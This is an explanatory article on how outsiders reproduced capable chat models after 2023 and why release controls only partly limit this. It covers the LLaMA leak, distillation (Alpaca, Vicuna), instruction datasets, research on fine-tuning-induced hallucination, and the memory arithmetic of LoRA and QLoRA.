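# Reproducing capable AI models outside their developers, and the limits of release control

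## What can be copied and what a developer can control

A chat model is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own machines and lets the public use it over the internet. Many of the strongest chat models since then have also been proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the model and sells or gives away its answers. In early 2023, volunteers, students and small companies began building chat models that imitated the proprietary ones, often for a few hundred dollars, and running them on laptops.

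Outsiders' work to reproduce capable models matters to anyone who wants to limit the spread of those models, whether to protect a business or to prevent misuse. Release control means any measure a developer or government takes to limit who can use, copy or change a model. How much these measures can achieve depends on what outsiders can copy, which in turn depends on how developers build chat models.

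### From base model to chat model

The work has two stages, and the first, pretraining, costs far more than the second. In pretraining, a program feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, trained its LLaMA base models in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips.

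A base model on its own makes a poor assistant. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how such a line would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

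That further training is the second stage, fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to produce similar answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a second network, a reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Many later imitators took only the first step, which requires just a collection of requests and good answers (an instruction dataset).

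Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion calculations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. Training on the contractors' answers took 4.9, and the complete fine-tuning procedure took 60, or under 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model little that is new, and mostly "unlocks" abilities it already has from pretraining, making them easy to use.

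### The model as a file

A trained model consists of one or more files of weights and a fairly short program that uses them to compute answers. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights, which fill about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduced this to 4 gigabytes on programmer Simon Willison's laptop (2023). In a talk quoted in earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs*, Willison described the contents of such a file as "just numbers". A copy of the file works exactly as well as the original, and the developer cannot recall it.

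Users of a proprietary model never receive this file. Their software sends requests through an API, the interface to a model that runs on the provider's computers, and gets text in return. This gives the provider a good deal of control. Ouyang and colleagues mention restricting a model to certain applications, watching for misuse, cutting off those who misuse it, and capping the rate of requests. They also acknowledge that the public can see less of the system and that the provider alone decides where to draw each line. All of these measures operate on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to someone running a copy of the weights elsewhere. If the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can train the model again.

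### Early 2023

Such files came into general circulation over about two months. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers, case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (Guzman, 2023) reported that anyone could then download the model, alter it and deploy it. By 11 March Willison had LLaMA running on a MacBook with llama.cpp, a program by Georgi Gerganov that, unlike Meta's own code, did not need Nvidia hardware. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. On 30 March the research group LMSYS released Vicuna, which it had made by training LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training at around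 $300. In April the OpenAssistant project published *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a dataset of conversations written by human volunteers that developers could use for fine-tuning instead of a proprietary model's output.

### Four routes to a comparable model

An outsider can train a model from scratch, fine-tune an available base model on collected data, distil a proprietary model through its API, or obtain the model's weights. The obstacles are so different that a measure that blocks one route may do nothing to block the others.

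Training from scratch requires no access to the original model. Touvron and colleagues trained their LLaMA models only on public data, and the one with 13 billion weights still beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so keeping GPT-3's training data private did not prevent others from matching its performance. Computing power is the larger barrier. The final training run took 82,432 chip-hours for the smallest LLaMA and just over a million for the largest. The team estimated that the whole project used about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs account for 777. Much of the remainder presumably went on experiments. Published methods let other developers skip some of those experiments, so keeping methods secret has some value even when the data are public.

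Fine-tuning an available base model avoids nearly all of this expense. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model in three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours; pretraining that model had taken about 3,400 times as many. A limit on computing power that is loose enough to permit ordinary university research will not stop a job of that size. Wolfe, in *Beyond LLaMA*, concluded that people could now train models of ChatGPT's quality, or something close to it, for a few hundred dollars, but that figure covers only the fine-tuning. The computing bill for Alpaca implies a rate of at most about $4 per chip-hour, and at that rate pretraining would have cost as much as $340,000 for the smallest LLaMA and over $4 million for the largest. Meta had already paid for the pretraining, so the imitators did not have to. The developer of the base model is therefore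 best placed to hinder this route, but may have no stake in the proprietary model that outsiders want to imitate.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alpaca's teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available through the API. The Stanford team showed it examples from a set of 175 human-written tasks and had it produce more, which gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. OpenAI could see those requests, and its terms of use prohibited developing competing models, which Taori and colleagues gave as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. However, account rules don't cover all distillation. LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, a public website. This required no bulk requests to OpenAI, whose monitoring would have shown only ordinary people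 chatting. Distillation also requires a model to train, so Alpaca and Vicuna both depended on LLaMA as well as on OpenAI.

The remaining route is to obtain the weights, through publication, a leak or theft. Until the weights get out, the developer controls access to them through security. After that, it has only the licence, which works on people who are willing to obey it or whom the developer can find and sue. The Stanford group respected Meta's ban on commercial use, but an anonymous downloader from 4chan had much less reason to do so.

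| Route | Controls that bear on it | Controls that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Secrecy of methods; limits on computing power | Account rules; security of the original's weights; licences on the original |
| Fine-tuning an available base model | The base model's licence; security of its weights before any release | Limits on computing power; the proprietary developer's secrecy and security |
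| Distilling through an API | Account rules, monitoring and rate limits; the licence of the student's base model | Security of the teacher's weights; secrecy about the teacher's training; limits on computing power |
| Obtaining the weights | Security, until the file is out; licences, against those who obey or can be found | Account rules; secrecy of methods; limits on computing power for training |

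Developers have more control over a hosted service than over material they have released, as Alpaca's public demo shows. Taori and colleagues put a content filter on the demo and a statistical watermark in its text, but acknowledged that people could get around both once they had the weights or had trained their own copy. They later shut the demo down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter. Withdrawing the data and recipe, which they had published at the same time as the demo, would have been less effective because readers could already have saved them.

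### Open weights and open source

Developers can publish more or less of a model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the software for preparing the data, training the model and running it, and enough information about the training data for others to understand and re-create it. People must also be free to use, study, change and share the system. Many models that their developers advertise as open source do not meet this definition. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and called the model open source, although the licence ruled out some uses and Meta had not disclosed where the training data came from.

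Someone who has only a model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and pass it on, but cannot check what went into it or repeat the pretraining with a change. The first LLaMA was unusual because Meta restricted the weights but described the data and training settings in detail. In April 2023, Together AI began using that description to rebuild the dataset publicly as RedPajama, which initially had about 1.2 trillion tokens. The description thus helped outsiders work towards training a model from scratch, whereas the leaked weights had helped them fine-tune the existing one. Fully open models remain rare. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few sizeable ones.

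### The same model or a similar one

A copy of a model's weights has all the abilities and faults of the original, including those nobody has noticed yet. If someone instead trains a different model to reproduce the original's behaviour, the new model resembles the original on the kinds of request its training data covered but may be much weaker on others.

Alpaca illustrates the second case. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. But the judges were five of the students who built Alpaca, and the requests concerned topics such as emails, social media and office software, where fluency and the right format matter a lot. The Alpaca team also found that it made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had stopped being true in 1974. Alpaca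 had also picked up habits from text-davinci-003, such as giving shorter answers than ChatGPT. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna achieved more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

This pattern fits OpenAI's account of fine-tuning as a way to draw out abilities a model already has. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects where guessing earns about 25 per cent, Touvron and colleagues reported 35.1 per cent for Alpaca's base model and cited 77.4 per cent for code-davinci-002, a close relative of Alpaca's teacher. The comparison is rough because neither figure is for Alpaca or its teacher, but 52,000 examples of good answers are unlikely to close a gap of that size. When Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their largest model on instructions, its score rose by only 5.5 points, from 63.4 to 68.9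 per cent.

How far an imitation falls short therefore depends heavily on the base model its makers can get. As of July 2026, the largest open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly 400 times as many as the model Alpaca was built on. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, and few people own a machine that could run Kimi K3. But an outsider with enough hardware can now start from a far stronger base than the Stanford students had, so the weaknesses of the 2023 imitations are poor evidence of what they could build.

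## Building an instruction dataset

In 2023, people outside the large developers built instruction datasets by writing requests and answers by hand, having a stronger model generate them, or collecting conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Writing an answer by hand can take many minutes, while a generated example cost about a cent or less and the posted conversations were free. The method also affects which mistakes and habits the model learns.

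### Examples written by people

The OpenAssistant project, run through the German non-profit LAION, asked volunteers to play both the user and the assistant. Its web app stored their messages as conversation trees. The root of each tree is an opening prompt, which branches into several alternative replies from volunteers acting as the assistant. Each reply then branches into possible next messages from the user. Every path down from the root reads as a conversation, so one tree provides many examples.

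*OpenAssistant Conversations* describes how the app broke the work into small tasks, so that even volunteers who soon lost interest contributed something usable. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to extend into conversation trees. Several other volunteers checked each chosen prompt for spam and unsuitable content before others wrote replies. Writing as the assistant took the most effort, often including some research, and earned extra points on the site's leaderboards. In its guidelines, the project told these writers to be polite, concise and helpful, to warn of dangers, and to refuse requests for anything illegal. Volunteers also labelled messages for hate speech and personal information, rated them on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies to the same message. The project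 used a variant of Tideman's method, a procedure for counting ranked votes, to combine conflicting rankings.

The app automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed messages with other warning labels. Since volunteers far outnumbered moderators, the project also kept a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had attracted. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, later gave the deleted messages an average toxicity score of 4.6 per cent, against 1.0 per cent for those that stayed. Both scores are low, probably because moderators also removed messages for factual errors or poor grammar, which a toxicity filter alone would have missed.

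More than 13,500 volunteers produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, which cover 35 languages and carry 461,292 quality ratings. Of the messages, 8,576 are synthetic. The portion usable for fine-tuning is smaller than these totals, because 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees contain only an opening prompt. The 10,968 complete trees hold 92,365 messages, or about eight each, and the project recommends these for most purposes.

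The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, which would have cost more than $300,000 even at 50 cents each. Companies donated the computing. Relying on enthusiasts skewed the dataset. A small number of heavy contributors wrote much of it, and the project reports that 89.1 per cent of annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26. English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had publicised the project. The team tried to keep out copied answers but could not rule out that some users had automated their contributions.

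OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked the outputs of the model being trained. The OpenAssistant team suspects that this is part of the reason reinforcement learning with its rankings brought less consistent improvement than OpenAI had reported.

Databricks, an American data-software company, used its own staff instead. In March and April 2023 more than 5,000 employees wrote the Dolly dataset, with prizes for the most productive. They covered seven kinds of task, including summarising, brainstorming and answering questions, and could copy reference passages from Wikipedia but not use AI to write answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of 12 instruction datasets, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) counted 15,011 examples in Dolly, all single exchanges. On average, its answers are less than half as long as OpenAssistant's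 and its prompts are over three times as long, presumably because many include a passage to work from. Dolly therefore gives a model plenty of practice in handling supplied text but none in continuing a conversation. Its cost is hard to state because the employees were already on the payroll.

### Examples generated by a model

Writing instructions by hand is slow, and people tend to think of the same few kinds of task. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a language model do most of the writing. They and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. Their program then repeated four steps, using GPT-3 throughout:

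1. It showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the human-written seeds and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had it continue the list.
2. It had GPT-3 judge whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. It had GPT-3 write examples for the instruction. For most tasks GPT-3 wrote the input first and then the answer. For classification it wrote the answer first, because otherwise it kept producing inputs of one kind. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct ones.
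4. It filtered the results. A new instruction went into the pool only if its overlap with every existing one, on a measure of shared word sequences called ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. The program also dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, examples with the same input but different answers, and answers that merely repeated the input.

This process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600, or 0.7 cents an example. The filters check form and variety, but not whether an answer is right. A team member reviewed 200 examples and judged 92 per cent of the instructions to be sensible tasks, but only 58 per cent of the answers to be acceptable and 54 per cent of the examples to be sound in every part.

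GPT-3 still followed instructions far better after training on this data. On 119 unseen tasks, its average score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. Even an example with a wrong answer can help with this, because it shows what an answer looks like. In human ratings of its responses to everyday requests, gains nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. Improving the answers then helped more than adding examples. When the team kept the requests but had the stronger text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, the resulting model did 10 per cent better.

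Taori and colleagues applied this lesson to Alpaca from the start, using text-davinci-003 to generate both the instructions and the answers. They kept the 175 seeds but simplified the procedure: they no longer handled classification separately, and they produced one example per instruction. The 52,000 examples cost under $500, or at most 0.96 cents each.

Prices soon fell further. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Nomic AI collected roughly a million pairs between 20 and 26 March 2023. The company took requests from existing public collections, including programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, and sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which cost a tenth as much per token as text-davinci-003. Removing failed and malformed responses left about 806,000 pairs, and discarding one whole source whose answers were too similar left 437,605. The API bill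 was about $500, or 0.05 cents for each pair collected and 0.11 cents for each one kept, so a developer could afford to discard half the data.

### Conversations collected from users

LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT and paid for neither the requests nor the answers. The requests also came from people who wanted the answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found users asking for programming help, advice on formatting a résumé, role-play, pronunciation tips and fan fiction. Many of the conversations have several exchanges, while each Alpaca example has only one, and ShareGPT's answers are on average more than five times as long.

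LMSYS then had to clean the data by converting the web pages to plain text, removing poor or inappropriate material and splitting long conversations to fit the model. It did not publish the resulting dataset, so Wang, Ivison and colleagues used a copy that an anonymous user had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Nobody can say exactly how this copy differs from Vicuna's data. The copy came to 168,864 examples when split into blocks of up to 2,048 tokens.

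People who post their ChatGPT conversations want others to read them, but haven't necessarily agreed to their use in training. The conversations may contain personal details about the user or someone else, and collected copies remain even if the user later deletes the original. The quality of the answers is also uncertain, since nobody graded them. The data covers only what people using ChatGPT at the time chose to share, and they probably posted striking conversations more often than ordinary ones. It also includes ChatGPT's refusals, which a student model will learn to imitate. Volunteers soon circulated versions of the data with the refusals removed.

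A later project, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), offered the public free access to OpenAI's models in return for consent to collect and release the conversations, and gathered about a million. This approach loses much of the saving because the researchers have to pay for every answer.

### How the data shows in the finished model

Training the same base model on several datasets is the best way to see what each contributes. Wang, Ivison and colleagues did this with the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, and the table gives some of their results. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's requests with answers from GPT-4. The columns show the percentage correct on MMLU's multiple-choice knowledge questions and on school mathematics problems, a score for reading questions in 11 languages, and how often GPT-4 rated the model's answer above one by text-davinci-003.

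| Training data | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reading in 11 languages | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | – |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 70.5 |
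| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 56.5 |

Training LLaMA on the Self-Instruct data lowered its knowledge test score by 12 points, although the same data had greatly improved GPT-3. The drop probably happened because GPT-3 wrote the answers. This LLaMA model was already better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so it was trained on the answers of a weaker model that was often wrong. A developer who reuses an old dataset on a newer base model risks the same drop.

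Other faults are stylistic. GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca requests are two and a half times as long as the original answers. Training on them nearly tripled the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the resulting model, but raised that model's knowledge score by only 1.9 points. GPT-4 tends to prefer long and varied answers, so much of the gain in preference may be due to length.

The reading scores are harder to interpret. Most of the chat datasets lowered them. OpenAssistant covers 35 languages and still lowered the score by nearly ten points, so the use of mainly English data may not explain the drop. The reading test rewards short answers that match a reference, and models that have learned to chat may lose points simply for wordiness. That would also explain why Dolly, whose answers are brief and often based on a supplied passage, did well.

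No dataset gave the best results on every test. A mixture that included human-written data, machine-generated data and worked solutions to reasoning problems had the highest average across the study's six tests. A gap in the data usually leaves the model weak in the corresponding skill, and adding suitable examples is often the cheapest fix.

### Schulman's argument

Even correct answers in a fine-tuning dataset can apparently cause a model to invent facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in an April 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder. He pictured a base model as holding a web of facts from pretraining. In his account, fine-tuning on a small dataset adds few facts and mainly teaches the model how to turn the ones it has into answers.

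Suppose an instruction dataset pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "sci-fi". If the base model already holds this fact, it learns to give it when asked. Suppose another question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The answer, *Solo*, is correct, but if the film did not appear in the pretraining text, the model has nothing to connect it with. It can instead learn to give a plausible title when asked about an unfamiliar film. After thousands of such examples, it will answer confidently whether or not it holds the fact.

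Distillation seems likely to make this worse, since the teacher is usually larger and contains more facts than the student. Schulman predicted that models trained the way Alpaca was would hallucinate (assert invented facts) more often. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that the student can also learn to withhold a correct answer, if the teacher responds "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered. Schulman's remedy was to include examples that express doubt or admit a mistake, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so.

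The argument also applies to answers written by people. A human writer doesn't know which facts the base model holds either, and Schulman said as much about OpenAI's own human-written data. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* presented OpenAssistant as a way out because the project planned to add reinforcement learning and did not copy ChatGPT's biases. Both are advantages, but human authorship alone does not remove the problem. OpenAssistant's volunteers often looked things up, so their replies may well contain facts that the base model lacked.

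In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it more likely to state false ones. They took questions and correct answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorted them by what Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew. They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different random set of four example questions with answers, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions.

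The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact did slightly more harm than learning to answer with a known one did good. This result counts against Goldberg's earlier view that memorising a new fact is harmless to a model, if not very useful.

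Unknown facts did more harm the longer the model trained. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance peaked, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all. The team also trained a model only on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. It got 95.6 per cent right at the earlier point and 55.8 per cent at the later one.

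*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect in longer texts. The researchers had a version of Llama 2 write short biographies and measured the percentage of claims that were correct. The model scored 55.4% with access to reference documents and 39.1% without. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the biographies written with the documents, and another on those written without. The first copy scored 35.7% and the second 37.9%. Both made about 13.5 correct claims per biography, but the first made 23.7 false claims and the second 21.8.

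Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that OpenAI's own InstructGPT results showed less hallucination after training on human-written answers. But OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text in the prompt, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions the model must answer from memory. The other objection was that training that changes all the weights can add new facts, so the model need not learn to make up answers. Gekhman and colleagues' model did learn the new facts, but it did worst on everything else once it had learned them.

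The experiments therefore support Schulman's account of the mechanism. They also support extending it to human-written data, since the Wikidata answers didn't come from a language model. They give less support to his prediction about Alpaca. Neither experiment used ChatGPT's answers, and most imitators trained only briefly (Alpaca's makers went through their data three times). Gekhman and colleagues would expect unknown facts to do little harm in such short training. Alpaca did invent facts more often than its teacher, but a small base model with fewer facts to draw on would do that anyway.

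Researchers have not settled why learning a new fact damages a model's knowledge of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the words of a newly learned answer became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which suggests that the model applies the new fact too widely.

A dataset builder can guard against the problem by first testing which facts the base model knows. Gekhman and colleagues found that dropping unknown facts protected the model during long training and did no harm in short training. Keeping only the facts that the base model always got right can be too strict, however. A model trained on those facts scored 40.5 per cent, compared with 43.6 for one trained on facts the base model sometimes got right. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that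 a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" therefore teaches the model to respond the same way to other unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues kept human answers for creative requests but used the base model's own answers for factual ones. Together with a matching change to the later preference training, this raised the share of correct claims by 5.6 points without making the model less helpful.

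All of these methods fit the data to one base model, so a published dataset can't be right for every model that people train on it.

### Reasoning traces and the later open datasets

By 2025 the most sought-after data had become reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. Training on these traces can teach a smaller model to work in the same way. OpenAI hid the full traces of its reasoning models, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose traces anyone could read. The OpenThoughts project published 114,000 of them that month. The project has used open-weight models that it can run itself to generate traces, so there is no account for a proprietary developer to monitor or close.

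For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which steps in preparing such data are worthwhile. They used the results to build OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. The best ways to choose questions were to have a model rate their difficulty or to favour those that drew long answers. Collecting up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. The best teacher model was QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though R1 scored higher on some of the tests the team cared about.

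Checking the answers mattered less than one would expect. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code, and the project did this for its first release. In the later experiments, however, no method of discarding doubtful answers brought a significant improvement. Perhaps a trace that ends in a mistake still contains mostly useful steps, much as GPT-3 had learned from examples that were often wrong. Checks still matter for factual data, where a wrong answer has no useful steps to learn from.

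The Tülu datasets, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, show how general-purpose collections developed. The mixture of seven datasets in the table above was the first. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved mixture five months later. Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with about 939,000 prompts. The institute decided which skills it wanted, then found or generated data for each. Tülu 3 includes about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and about 7,000 examples from OpenAssistant, so volunteers' writing makes up less than 1 per cent of the prompts. In November 2025 the institute released a successor, Dolci, with its Olmo 3 models. Dolci includes reasoning traces and draws on OpenThoughts3.

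As datasets grew, they became more likely to contain the questions used to test the finished model. Users paste exam questions into chatbots, and public collections often overlap. As early as 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues left OpenAI's newer models out of one comparison because those models had probably been trained on the test data. Such contamination inflates scores, and outsiders cannot detect it reliably without the training data.

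Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe a procedure for removing test questions from training data. They counted a test question as matching a training example if runs of eight tokens shared by the two covered more than half of the question. They treated a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2 per cent of the questions in any test. If that test was reserved for the final evaluation, they removed the whole dataset. If they used the test during development, they removed the whole dataset unless this noticeably weakened the model, in which case they removed only the matching examples. The method catches copied wording but can miss paraphrased or translated questions.

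## Fine-tuning a chat model on a small budget

Once developers have an instruction dataset, they continue training a base model on it, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the data now consists of requests with answers, and the training program usually scores only the predictions inside the answers.

### The loss on the answer

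At each position in the answer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the answer so far. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and a marker that ends the answer. A base model might give these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Most of it comes from the end marker, because a base model tends to continue the text. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly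 to reduce it. If the probability of the end marker rises to 0.9 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 0.34, although the model has gained no information about France.

The model reads the request, but the loss excludes the request's tokens, so training doesn't teach the model to write users' questions. LMSYS did the same with Vicuna's longer conversations, computing the loss only on the chatbot's messages. In *QLoRA*, however, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) computed the loss only on the answers in datasets of single exchanges, but trained on whole OpenAssistant conversations, including the users' messages.

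### Memory for full fine-tuning

For a small team, memory is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. A model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but training it takes eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the memory needed with Adam, the most common algorithm for adjusting weights:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For 7 billion weights |
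|---|---|---|
| The weight at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Its gradient (how the loss changes with the weight) | 2 | 14 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight at 32 bits | 4 | 28 GB |
| A running average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| A running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Adam uses the two averages to decide how far to move each weight. The precise copy is needed because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure.

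The training program also has to store the intermediate results of the model's calculations, which it uses to compute the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take up about 60 gigabytes for a model of only 1.5 billion weights when the program processes 32 texts of a thousand tokens at once. Discarding most of them and recalculating them when needed reduces this to about 8 gigabytes but requires roughly a third more computation. LMSYS used this technique for Vicuna because Vicuna's training texts could be up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with 512 for Alpaca.

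Taori and colleagues trained Alpaca on A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one chip could not hold the 112 gigabytes of stored numbers. They used software that, like ZeRO, divides these numbers among the chips instead of keeping a full set on each. With eight chips, each held about 14 gigabytes, plus the intermediate results.

### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of this memory. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of weights that multiply the numbers passing through the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

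output = Wx + BAx

Many of the matrices in the smallest LLaMA are 4,096 by 4,096, so each holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every weight in W, but only in combinations of eight patterns. The method assumes that fine-tuning requires a fairly simple change to the model. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

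Hu and colleagues added these adapters to only some of the matrices in each layer. Putting two adapters in each of the smallest LLaMA's 32 layers gives about 4.2 million numbers to train. Only these numbers need gradients and Adam's averages, so at 16 bytes each they take up about 67 megabytes. The frozen weights take up only their original 14 gigabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and trained 25 per cent faster.

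The saved adapter is also tiny. For GPT-3 it took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a complete fine-tuned model. Developers can add BA to W permanently after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. Or they can publish the adapter alone, and anyone with the base model can apply it. Dettmers and colleagues released 32 adapters for LLaMA this way, without distributing Meta's weights.

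Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning on LLaMA when they adapted only two matrices per layer, which was then standard practice. Adapting all the main matrices in every layer closed the gap, while changing the rank made little difference. They also found that the usual settings for full fine-tuning were poor, so comparisons that use those settings can make LoRA look better than it is.

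### QLoRA

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the memory. Dettmers and colleagues therefore stored them in 4 bits each, a method they called QLoRA. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Most weights lie close to zero, so if the values were evenly spaced, many would rarely be used. QLoRA spaces the values so that each would be used about equally often if the weights followed a bell curve.

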